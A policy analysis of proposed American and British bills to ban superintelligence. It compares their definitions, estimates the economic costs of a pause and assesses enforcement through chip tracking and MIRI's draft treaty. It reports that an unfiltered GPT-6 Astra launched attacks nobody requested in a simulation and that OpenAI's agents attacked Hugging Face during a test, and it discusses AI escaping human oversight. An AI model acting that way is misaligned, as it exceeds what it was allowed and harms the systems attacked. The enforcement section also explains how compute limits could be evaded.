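The ban on fine-tuning extends the pause far beyond the laboratories. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, is well above the threshold. Fine-tuning a copy on 100 million tokens of medical letters would take a hospital about 2.4 × 10^20 operations by the usual formula, or about one 150,000th of the original training, but the ban would still apply because the hospital would be modifying an advanced system. The hospital could freely adapt the smallest model in the family, which has 8 billion weights and falls below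 the threshold because its training took only about 7 × 10^23 operations.

A halt to all modification could also hinder safety work. The department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which developers often do by training the model further. Without an exception for repairs, a company that discovered during the pause that its model helped people make poisons could withdraw the model or add an external filter, but couldn't retrain it.

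AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher. Its definitions apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Llama 3.1 would not count as advanced. That bill is about testing AI systems to inform Congress, yet the 2026 bill attaches a heavier consequence to a lower threshold. This is strange, because a legislator who expected some systems near the threshold to be misclassified would do the opposite.

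### A definition by harm to the state

The British bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, comes from Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley. The campaign group ControlAI, whose founder rejects slowing down as a substitute for a ban, drafted the bill and published it on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The bill aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and abroad, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

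Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment to another bill, with a definition that shows how his approach differs from Sanders and Casar's. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a system counts as superintelligent if it can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and destabilise international relations. The definition doesn't mention intelligence. ControlAI thinks it could have been the world's first legal definition of superintelligence if Parliament had accepted the amendment.

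This definition has the advantage of describing what people fear. Sobel argued for the amendment by pointing to coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and said that a superintelligence beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. Officials also wouldn't have to count domains or decide which humans to compare the system with. A system that was poor at other tasks would still qualify if it could bring down the country's defences.

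Because it includes escape from human oversight, this definition is also the closest of the new ones to a rule about controllability. However, a system must meet all three conditions. A model that could escape oversight and stay hidden for years but couldn't attack anything would be outside the definition. So would a system that its owner fully controlled and used to attack another country, because it hadn't escaped anyone's oversight. The owner might find it hard to prove that it never could, though.

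The main weakness of a definition based on effects is that people learn about the effects too late. If the government waits until a system has compromised national security, the ban does nothing to prevent that harm. If it acts on the word "can", it has to predict what a system could do outside the laboratory, using the same tests that leave so much doubt about frontier models. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on its target. A system that could break into an electricity network with old software might fail against a modern one, so the same model could count as a superintelligence in one country but not in another.

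### Five systems under five definitions

The table applies the main definitions to five systems. The entries for GPT-6 Astra are the least certain, because they depend on test results and on figures that OpenAI hasn't published.

| System | 3 September definition | 23 September definition | Precursor list | Pause at 10^25 | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-folding model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it helps people design weapons | Not covered | Not covered |
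| GPT-6 Astra | Probably covered | Disputed | Probably covered | Almost certainly covered | Unclear |
| Small fine-tuned open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on its training | Not covered | Not covered |
| Swarm of ordinary agents | Depends on whether a swarm is one system | Depends on whether a swarm is one system | Covered if it can attack computers without permission | Depends on the underlying model | Covered if it could do enough damage |
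| Superhuman system that only answers questions | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Almost certainly covered | Probably not covered |

A protein-folding model predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It does this far better than any person, but it does nothing else, so it isn't a superintelligence under any of the definitions. Its training also uses far fewer operations than the threshold. Even ESM3, an unusually large model that also designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train. Only the precursor list might cover such a model, because a program that helps chemists design a medicine might also help someone design a toxin.

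The case against GPT-6 Astra rests mainly on the precursors. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, an unfiltered version carried out attacks that nobody had requested, which looks like a capacity for unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI could reply that the version on sale has filters. The case would then depend on whether the law applies to the model or to the product around it.

The precursor list has no minimum level of ability, so it can apply to weak systems. If someone fine-tuned a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to write fraudulent emails, it would have a banned trait, deceiving humans. Fraud is already illegal, and few people would fear that this model could disempower humanity, but under the list it could count as a step towards superintelligence.

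A swarm poses the reverse problem. A thousand agents could work together like those in the July attack, but run on a cheaper model that trails human experts in most domains. The group might still do things that no single agent could, just as a thousand average programmers can build software that the best programmer couldn't finish alone. American judges would have to decide whether the group was "a system", whereas judges applying the British amendment would only have to look at what the group could do. Running more copies also adds no training compute, so the pause would treat one agent and a million alike.

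The two approaches differ most clearly on the system that only answers questions. The American definitions cover it because it outperforms people, although their half about disempowerment doesn't, since the system can plan but can't carry anything out. Sobel's British amendment would probably allow it because it does nothing autonomously, at least until a customer connected it to a program that acted on its answers. People who mainly fear escape will prefer the British result, while the American one makes more sense to those who think a superhuman adviser would soon be in control anyway.

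### Can better drafting repair the definitions?

Defenders of such laws can point out that every legal category has borderline cases. H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which plainly applies to a car even if people disagree about roller skates. Similarly, a chess program is clearly not a superintelligence, and a system that outperformed every specialist at every kind of mental work clearly would be.

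This is a good answer to anyone who says the term means nothing. But a park-keeper deals with cars that already exist, while a ban on superintelligence has to stop developers before a clear case exists. Their models would become more capable until they neared the banned level, so almost every real decision would concern a borderline system. Legislators therefore can't rely on the obvious cases and need a rule that someone can apply to a half-finished model.

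The sponsors handle training compute with adjustable thresholds. The secretary of the new department would revise the 10^25 threshold every year, and the 2025 testing bill lets an official propose a new definition by rule. This prevents the law from staying at a level that has become ordinary, as happened with the 2023 letter's comparison with GPT-4.

However, a duty to adjust the threshold doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it, which depends on what the threshold is for. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. To keep covering models of the same ability, the secretary would have to lower the threshold to about 1.25 × 10^24 after three years. Suppose also that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. To keep covering only the most advanced models, the secretary would have to raise it to 6.4 × 10^26 over the same period, more than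 500 times the first figure.

Other laws define things by their effects, so the idea isn't unworkable in itself. The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 lets prosecutors treat a new drug like a banned one if its chemical structure and its effects on the nervous system are substantially similar, so a chemist can't get around the ban by changing one atom. The law works partly because it combines an effect with a physical feature that a laboratory can measure. Legislators could do something similar with AI, for example by applying the definition of superintelligence only to models above a compute threshold. That would exempt the small model that writes spam, but also many small models working together.

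Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to do something unauthorised to a computer that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare or national security. This offence resembles Sobel's definition, but a court applying the Act can examine what a person has done, whereas Sobel's definition has to classify a system before it acts.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk" of injury. The Court found it too vague because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. It added that vague-sounding standards are usually acceptable when a court applies them to real conduct. A ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence would also require judges to imagine something that hasn't happened, and people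 could go to prison for 20 years as a result. A definite list of traits, each with its own test, would have a better chance in court.

### Bills that don't need to define superintelligence

Some proposals, such as the American AI Kill Switch Act, avoid the problem by requiring that someone be able to shut a system down. Applied to the five systems, this requirement has nearly the reverse effect of a superintelligence ban. The company that runs the superhuman question-answerer can comply by switching off its servers. The developer of the small open-weight model can't comply if the duty extends to copies on other people's computers. A shutdown duty is therefore useful for finding out who can stop which systems, but it is a poor way to identify the most powerful ones.

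Anthropic's proposal lets an authority block individual models, so Congress wouldn't have to define superintelligence. The authority would face a similar difficulty in defining an unacceptable risk, but it could revise its standard after each case, and a developer would get an answer about its own model before facing punishment. However, officials would have a great deal of discretion, and a company whose model they blocked could complain that they had allowed a rival's similar model.

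The data-centre moratorium bans an input to AI systems. Its definition is the clearest in any of the bills, because an inspector can apply it without a theory of intelligence, but it has the least to do with whether a system can be controlled. All five systems in the table could keep running in existing data centres.

### The politics after the November elections

The Trump administration opposes the bill's aims. In a speech to the UN General Assembly the day before the sponsors introduced the bill, the president said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He has also told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents because the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. If this usage spread, a ban on "superintelligence" could sound like a ban on all AI, which would make careful definitions even more necessary.

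The administration's written policy conflicts with the bill more directly. Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard. The bill's charters and approvals are a form of mandatory licensing, and Anthropic's proposed power to block models is in effect one too.

Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. A Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed it said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", though the bill would make the ban permanent. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants stronger safeguards,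 praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

The bill had poor prospects in the Republican-controlled Congress before the elections of 3 November, when Democrats won both chambers. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original House sponsors, said that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda on the first day. Both versions were still in committee in November. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce new ones and can rewrite the definitions then.

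In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called for a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republican votes. He would keep the prohibition until people had better control of the situation, which makes it a moratorium. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which doesn't define recursive self-improvement. Congress would have to decide how much human involvement makes the process legal. A ban that covers only AI improving AI with no human input would have the same loophole as the red line on self-improvement, because a manager's approval would make the process legal. A ban that covers any large acceleration of research by AI would forbid much of what frontier laboratories already do.

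A bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them, since several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley, have pushed for action. The president's veto is still the larger obstacle. Wiblin therefore expects the first successes to be smaller measures with support in both parties, such as whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reporting, better security against the theft of model weights and perhaps kill switches. Congress could also fund a regulator through a spending bill that the president can't easily veto.

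Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature, and these could help with the definitions. Wiblin suggests that Congress ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under oath which models they are training and how much compute they are using. Their answers would provide a more reliable count of the models covered by a threshold of 10^25 than outside estimates do.

Sobel's bill lacks the British government's backing, and private members' bills like his rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. MPs often introduce them to draw attention to an issue. The government has been cautious. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a written answer from December 2025 in which a technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that superintelligence was much debated but that people must take the possibility seriously. Sobel has since pointed out that a new government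 has given AI policy a place in the Cabinet, and that Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules on the most powerful AI.

The next serious attempt at legislation in Washington may be rushed. Wiblin guesses that only another shocking incident would win over the president or enough of Congress to override him. Many legislators joining the debate then would know little about AI, and the public might want the companies punished. He urges people to draft good legislation now, while they have time to get it right.

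## What would a moratorium or partial ban cost?

A halt to some types of AI would have four main drawbacks. Investors would lose part of what they have spent on chips and data centres. Customers would lose products, or keep products that nobody is allowed to improve. The public would miss out on some economic growth and medical progress, and a country that stopped alone could fall behind its rivals. Each drawback depends on whether the law forbids only superintelligence or also freezes current models. The pause in the September bill would freeze those above 10^25 operations.

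| Cost | Ban on superintelligence alone | Pause that also freezes current models |
|---|---|---|
| Investment already made | Equipment can still train and run lawful models | Equipment can run released models but not train large new ones |
| Products | Few affected, unless a current model meets the definition | Released products stay on sale unimproved, and unreleased ones wait |
| Growth and medical progress | Little lost at first, more as companies reach the legal limit | Losses start at once and may end with the pause |
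| Advantage over rivals | Small until a rival gets close to superintelligence | A rival a few months behind can catch up |

### Investment and existing products

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and in September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion. Together, these revenues are less than a fifth of the planned spending. The comparison is loose, because the four companies also build for their ordinary cloud business and have AI revenue of their own. Still, they are clearly spending much of this money because they expect future sales.

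Companies can't recover what they have already spent on equipment, with or without a halt, so the loss to society is what that equipment could have produced. Computing hardware also ages quickly. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, assumes that hardware loses 15% of its value a year. At that rate, a $40 billion cluster that stood idle for a year would lose about $6 billion. But few clusters would stand idle, because those barred from training new models could still run old ones.

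Shareholders could lose more than society does, since a fall in chip prices hurts the chips' owners but helps a university that rents them. If Sanders's ban lowered the stock prices of the largest AI companies, it would also shrink a public fund he has proposed. The Los Angeles Times reports that in June he introduced a bill to finance the fund with a one-time tax on those companies' stock.

In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a private investor, assumes that a pause would at first cut spending on training by 90%, partly offset as cheaper computing led people to run existing models more. The investor predicts interest rates of roughly 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without any AI regulation. This gap depends on assuming that economic growth without a pause would gradually rise to 30% a year by 2040, a rate the world economy has never come near. The estimated cost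 of a pause would be lower if slower growth were assumed.

A product whose model can't be modified loses value slowly. Suppose an accounting firm uses a model to prepare tax returns and the tax rules change in April. The firm can put the new rules into the model's instructions, but nobody could retrain the model to apply them more reliably during a pause on all modification. This is a nuisance after one year, and after five the firm may be doing much of the work by hand again. Withdrawing a product would cost its customers more right away, and the bill's list of precursors could force withdrawals that the pause would not.

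### What current AI has delivered

Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, objected to the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He considered these benefits already tangible and many of the worst risks speculative, so he argued that safety research should proceed alongside development. He also warned that China would not stop, so a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage without removing the risks.

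Castro is right that people already benefit from AI, but a ban on superintelligence would leave most existing systems on the market. Both the breakthroughs that a ban would prevent and the dangers of superintelligence are predictions. His objection is stronger against the pause, which would stop improvements to the kinds of models people already use.

Measured gains from AI are smaller than its use suggests. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. McKinsey found in August that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

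One possible reason is that work piles up at the next step. If programmers write nearly three times as much code but the same two people must approve every release, better models won't help much until the firm changes how it approves software. In that case, a short pause would cost little, because firms would still be learning to use the models they have. But factories also took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and the gains were large when they came, so small gains today are weak evidence that a long halt would cost little.

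How much ground the United States would lose to China depends mainly on whether China stops too. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that under standard investment theory it is better to wait when the outcome is extremely uncertain, yet the United States and China are both accelerating. He explains this as a race in which each side fears that the other will move first. Sanders wants an agreement that he compares to Reagan's nuclear treaty with Gorbachev. Such an agreement would prevent much of the loss if both sides kept to it.

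### Tools without agents

Sytsma estimates the potential cost of a partial ban that allows AI tools but forbids agents that can replace people. He compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can also do the work themselves, and companies can run as many copies as their computers allow.

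Across 1,000 simulations, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year on average and Tool World by 2.0%. By 2045, Agent World's output was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, though a few simulations with explosive growth raise that average a great deal. The median difference in annual growth was 2.6 percentage points, which over 20 years would make an economy about 65% larger. Tool World grew faster in 2% of the simulations.

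The most important assumption is how many AI workers a given amount of computing can support. Sytsma varies this number a thousandfold and calls the range highly speculative. He also leaves out limits on electricity and assumes that agents have been made safe. His result therefore estimates what safe agents might be worth, but supporters of a ban doubt that agents would be safe.

A ban on superintelligence alone would cost less than the gap between the two worlds, because less capable agents would remain legal. A temporary ban on agents would cost less than a permanent one, especially if it ended before the two economies had diverged much. In most simulations, Agent World starts to pull away within 10 to 15 years.

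### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He admits that he made up the risk figure. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

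g > δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption per person. In the United States, people's choices about risk put a year of life at about $250,000, and consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. A 1% risk then costs as much as losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. A 2% risk costs 12%, so society should switch the AI off at once.

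If society goes ahead, v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. Economists use a number called γ to measure how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. When γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of about 4%.

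The answer changes so much because well-being has an upper limit when γ is 2. With Jones's figures, well-being equals 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level counts as 1. Well-being is therefore 6 today and could never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. If people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now, they should accept at most a one-in-seven risk to become infinitely rich. Jones assumes they would get 2% richer every year anyway, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to about 7%.

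Medical progress changes the result again, because longer life does not lose its value in this way. In a second model, society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, with and without also halving the death rate.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
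| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

People would lose a great deal from a partial ban if they need the forbidden systems to live twice as long. If specialised systems that remain legal could halve the death rate by themselves, people would lose only consumption. By Jones's formula, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 would then fall from 29% to below 5%.

Jones mainly compares using the AI with never using it. He accepts that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* includes pauses, but an error in the code affected its published results. With the corrected code, released in August 2025, some pause is optimal in certain cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse because nobody would be left to rebuild, so they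 should accept less risk than his table allows.

### When slow adoption pays

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast an economy should switch to a new technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, switching is partly irreversible because some industries can't go back to the old technology if a disaster happens. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so waiting can be worthwhile.

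In one example, people initially believe there is a 20% chance that a disaster will occur. If a disaster does occur, it comes after 20 years on average, half the industries using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times what an affected industry produces. The estimated chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. The best policy in this example is to introduce the technology in the least dangerous industries first and take about 40 years to reach all of them.

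That is for a new technology that improves by 2.6% a year and an old one that improves by 2%. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement delays full adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power. The model discounts the future at 4% a year, so damage that starts at $1 a year equals about $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Waiting a few years loses only the early benefits, which are small compared with the later ones. When possible damages are smaller than an industry's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

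Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt too quickly if they don't bear all the damage they might cause. A tax on each industry could correct this. A simpler policy would ban the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk had fallen, which amounts to a partial ban based on use.

The model gives less support to a halt in development. In the model, the technology keeps improving even while nobody uses it, and people learn about its danger at the same rate however many industries have adopted it. A ban on training would slow the improvement and might also slow the learning. Acemoglu and Lensman recognise that early use may teach people about risks, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

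The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many situations, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. This seems right for harms such as misleading advertising, but not for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

### Counting deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the harm of delay in lives lost. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

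His simplest calculation supposes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years if it didn't kill them. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance of universal death, x, satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

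Few people would accept a 97% chance of death on those terms. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and his later models allow for this caution. He also uses them to work out how long to wait before building, instead of whether to build. A person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, so waiting is worthwhile only while safety research lowers the risk from AI fast enough. Suppose that risk starts at 50% and researchers cut it by a tenth every year. Under his basic timing model, people should wait a little over nine years, until the risk is about 19%. If researchers cut it by only a hundredth every year, waiting would lose more lives than it saved, and people should go ahead immediately.

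People would choose different dates depending on their age and health, because the old and sick have less time to wait than the young and healthy. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore choose an earlier date.

Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing the system widely. This supports a moratorium on deployment rather than development, but only if a developer can safely contain the finished system while studying it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so a pause that begins only when the system is ready may begin too late.

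The biggest omission in Bostrom's analysis is future generations, because he counts only people alive now. In an online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to analyze the question in terms of reducing existential risk but set that aside, and he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the acceleration he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who cares only about existing people can accept Bostrom's reasoning, but anyone who also wants humanity to have a long future should be willing to wait longer.

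### A break-even calculation

There are few direct estimates of the losses from a pause. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked how much of AI's benefit we would lose per unit of time paused, and had not seen any great analysis of this. We can still calculate how much safety a ban must provide to justify a given loss.

Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 50 years of world output, and a ban lowers output by 1% for ten years. Ignoring growth and discounting, the ban costs a tenth of a year's output (0.01 × 10). It pays if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

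0.1 / 50 = 0.2 percentage points.

Now suppose the ban leaves output 10% lower for good. Over the same 50 years, that is a loss of five years' output (0.1 × 50), so the ban must lower the risk by 10 percentage points, 50 times as much as before. Valuing the catastrophe at 100 years of output wouldn't change the required reduction, because the loss from the ban would also double and would still be a tenth of the loss from the catastrophe.

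The result depends mainly on whether the lost output comes back. A ban that lowers growth by one percentage point for ten years leaves output about 10% lower at the end. The economy may or may not catch up after that, so the two cases are easy to confuse. The ban is more expensive if the economy never catches up. If it catches up steadily over the next ten years, the total loss is about one year's output, and the ban must lower the risk by 2 points to justify its cost.

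If AI development catches up quickly after a moratorium ends, the moratorium costs less, but the sudden jump in capability makes ending it dangerous. Lifting the moratorium in steps would reduce that danger but cost more.

Sytsma calculates that a longer restriction, giving up Agent World until 2045, would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual output. If a catastrophe is valued at 50 years of output, that means lowering its risk by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points.

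Fifty years of output may be too low a value for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, uses the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. US output per person is around $86,000 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026), so each life is worth about 116 years of output per person. At that value, the ban that costs 1% of output for ten years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.09 percentage points.

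Jones also compares this with the pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He calculates that spending 5% of output a year to reduce catastrophic risk could be justified if that risk were 1% over the next two decades. This supports spending money on safety, but a ban is worth its cost only if it lowers the risk as effectively as other uses of the money would.

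Measuring everything in output also overstates the harm of permanent losses. With γ at 2 in Jones's model, consuming 10% less than today lowers well-being from 6 to about 5.9, just under 2%. A permanent ban with that effect would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 2 percentage points, rather than the 10 points implied by measuring in output. But if the ban also prevented a large fall in the death rate, it would have to lower the risk by far more.

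The calculation must also use the fall in total risk, not just the risk from AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it could expose people to them for longer. If a ban lowered the risk from AI by 1 percentage point but raised other risks by 0.9 points, total risk would fall by only 0.1 points, and even the cheap ban in the first example would not be worth its cost.

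## Could a ban be enforced?

The United States and China could probably enforce a limit on the largest training runs if both wanted to, because those runs take thousands of specialised chips that few factories can make. The limit would weaken as developers learned to train equally capable systems with fewer chips. Officials would then have to watch much smaller sites and the researchers who make training more efficient.

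The most detailed enforcement plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants to prevent superintelligence for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty and explains how inspectors might find chips and check what the chips are doing. Its estimates of what inspectors could detect are best read with some caution, because Scher and colleagues support a ban and nobody has tried such inspections on a large scale.

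### From the chip factory to the user

Advanced chips are hard to make in secret. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Officials could put inspectors in these factories, record each chip and track it to its buyer. But China is building its own chip supply chain, and foreign inspectors could enter its factories only with the Chinese government's consent.

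Enforcers could also look for data centres. Nvidia's H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and heat of a site that size, but smaller sites are harder to find. A government might disguise a large site as an aluminium smelter, which uses similar amounts of power, but an inspector who went inside would recognise the server racks at once.

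| H100 chips | Power for the chips | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Very high |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | Probably high |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Low |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Very low without a tip-off |

The times assume that each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic.

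Satellites can't show what the chips in a data center are computing, so a company could hide a banned training run in one that also serves customers. To detect it, inspectors would need records of the chips' work, measurements of network traffic or an employee willing to talk. Training by present methods sends far more data between chips than answering questions does, so inspectors could require slow cables between the chips. This would permit ordinary use but make large-scale training impractical.

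A trained model is a file, and one with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a copy unless someone reports it. The developer can monitor customers who use the model on its servers, but other people may learn of a private copy only when it attacks a computer or does something else visible.

Proposals for enforcing a ban usually focus on large training runs because they happen before a dangerous system exists, occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and cost more than most organisations can pay. If inspectors miss the run, they have to look for the trained model, which is a file that anyone can copy in an hour. Controlling large runs also affects almost no one else, since places like schools and hospitals don't train models on thousands of chips.

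### How a compute threshold ages

Suppose a law bans runs of 10^25 operations or more, and a developer has chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, the developer needs

10^25 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2,900 chips.

If better methods cut the computation needed for the same ability to a third each year, about 110 chips would be enough after three years. If they cut it to a sixth each year, about 14 would be enough. Inspectors would struggle to find a site with 110 chips. The owner of 14 chips wouldn't have to register them under MIRI's draft, which exempts groups of up to 16 H100s.

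The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold, so the sixfold rate is a little beyond the fast end. After three years, the developer in the example would need between about 20 and 490 chips.

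Progress over the next few years may fall outside even this range, because it comes partly in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold by itself. AI systems that help with research could speed up such discoveries. But Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past gain appears only in large training runs, and that small models have improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If they are right, a small secret project would benefit less than the example assumes.

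A regulator can keep lowering the threshold, but it will then have more sites to inspect. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations would match today's run of 10^25 after about two years. At six times a year, it would take about 15 months.

### Ways around a limit on training

A developer could divide the 2,900 chips among about 180 buildings, with 16 in each, and train one model across all of them. The difficulty is communication between the buildings, because sending the weights of a 70-billion-weight model, at two bytes each, takes about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second. Training would be far too slow if every site had to do this after each small adjustment, but it becomes practical if each site makes hundreds of adjustments before sharing its results. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that such a method could work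 with 500 times less communication. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers spread over three continents. By the usual formula, that run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the example's total.

MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, wherever they are. It also limits an unregistered group of chips to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so such a group could hold a model of up to roughly 80 billion weights. The limit would hinder anyone training a larger model across unregistered sites, though they could split the model between sites and accept slower training. The draft would make the 180 buildings illegal, but inspectors would still have to find them through sales records, network traffic or informants.

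Nobody can recall the open-weight models people have already downloaded, but Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to prevent large changes to them. Their draft would therefore ban further training of older models if that training uses more than 10^23 operations. But by their own figures, 16 unregistered chips could reach that limit in about ten weeks. Someone with half a million dollars and an ordinary office could break the rule without owning a cluster that the authorities track.

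Stealing a trained model also gets around limits on training. Wiblin suggests that the Chinese government may already be stealing models from American companies, though he offers no evidence. If he is right, racing ahead gains the United States less than it seems, since China would get each new model too. A halt by the American companies would at least stop them from producing better models to steal.

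Improvements made after training, or by using more computation on each answer, are also hard to police. They may use the same chips that serve ordinary customers, and it is easier for inspectors to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to tell training from use, because most of the computation goes into attempting tasks, which looks much like normal use, and only some goes into adjusting the weights.

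### The draft treaty from MIRI

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's version adds much more detail on inspections. It would postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would run it from day to day. The two governments would try to get nearly every other country to join.

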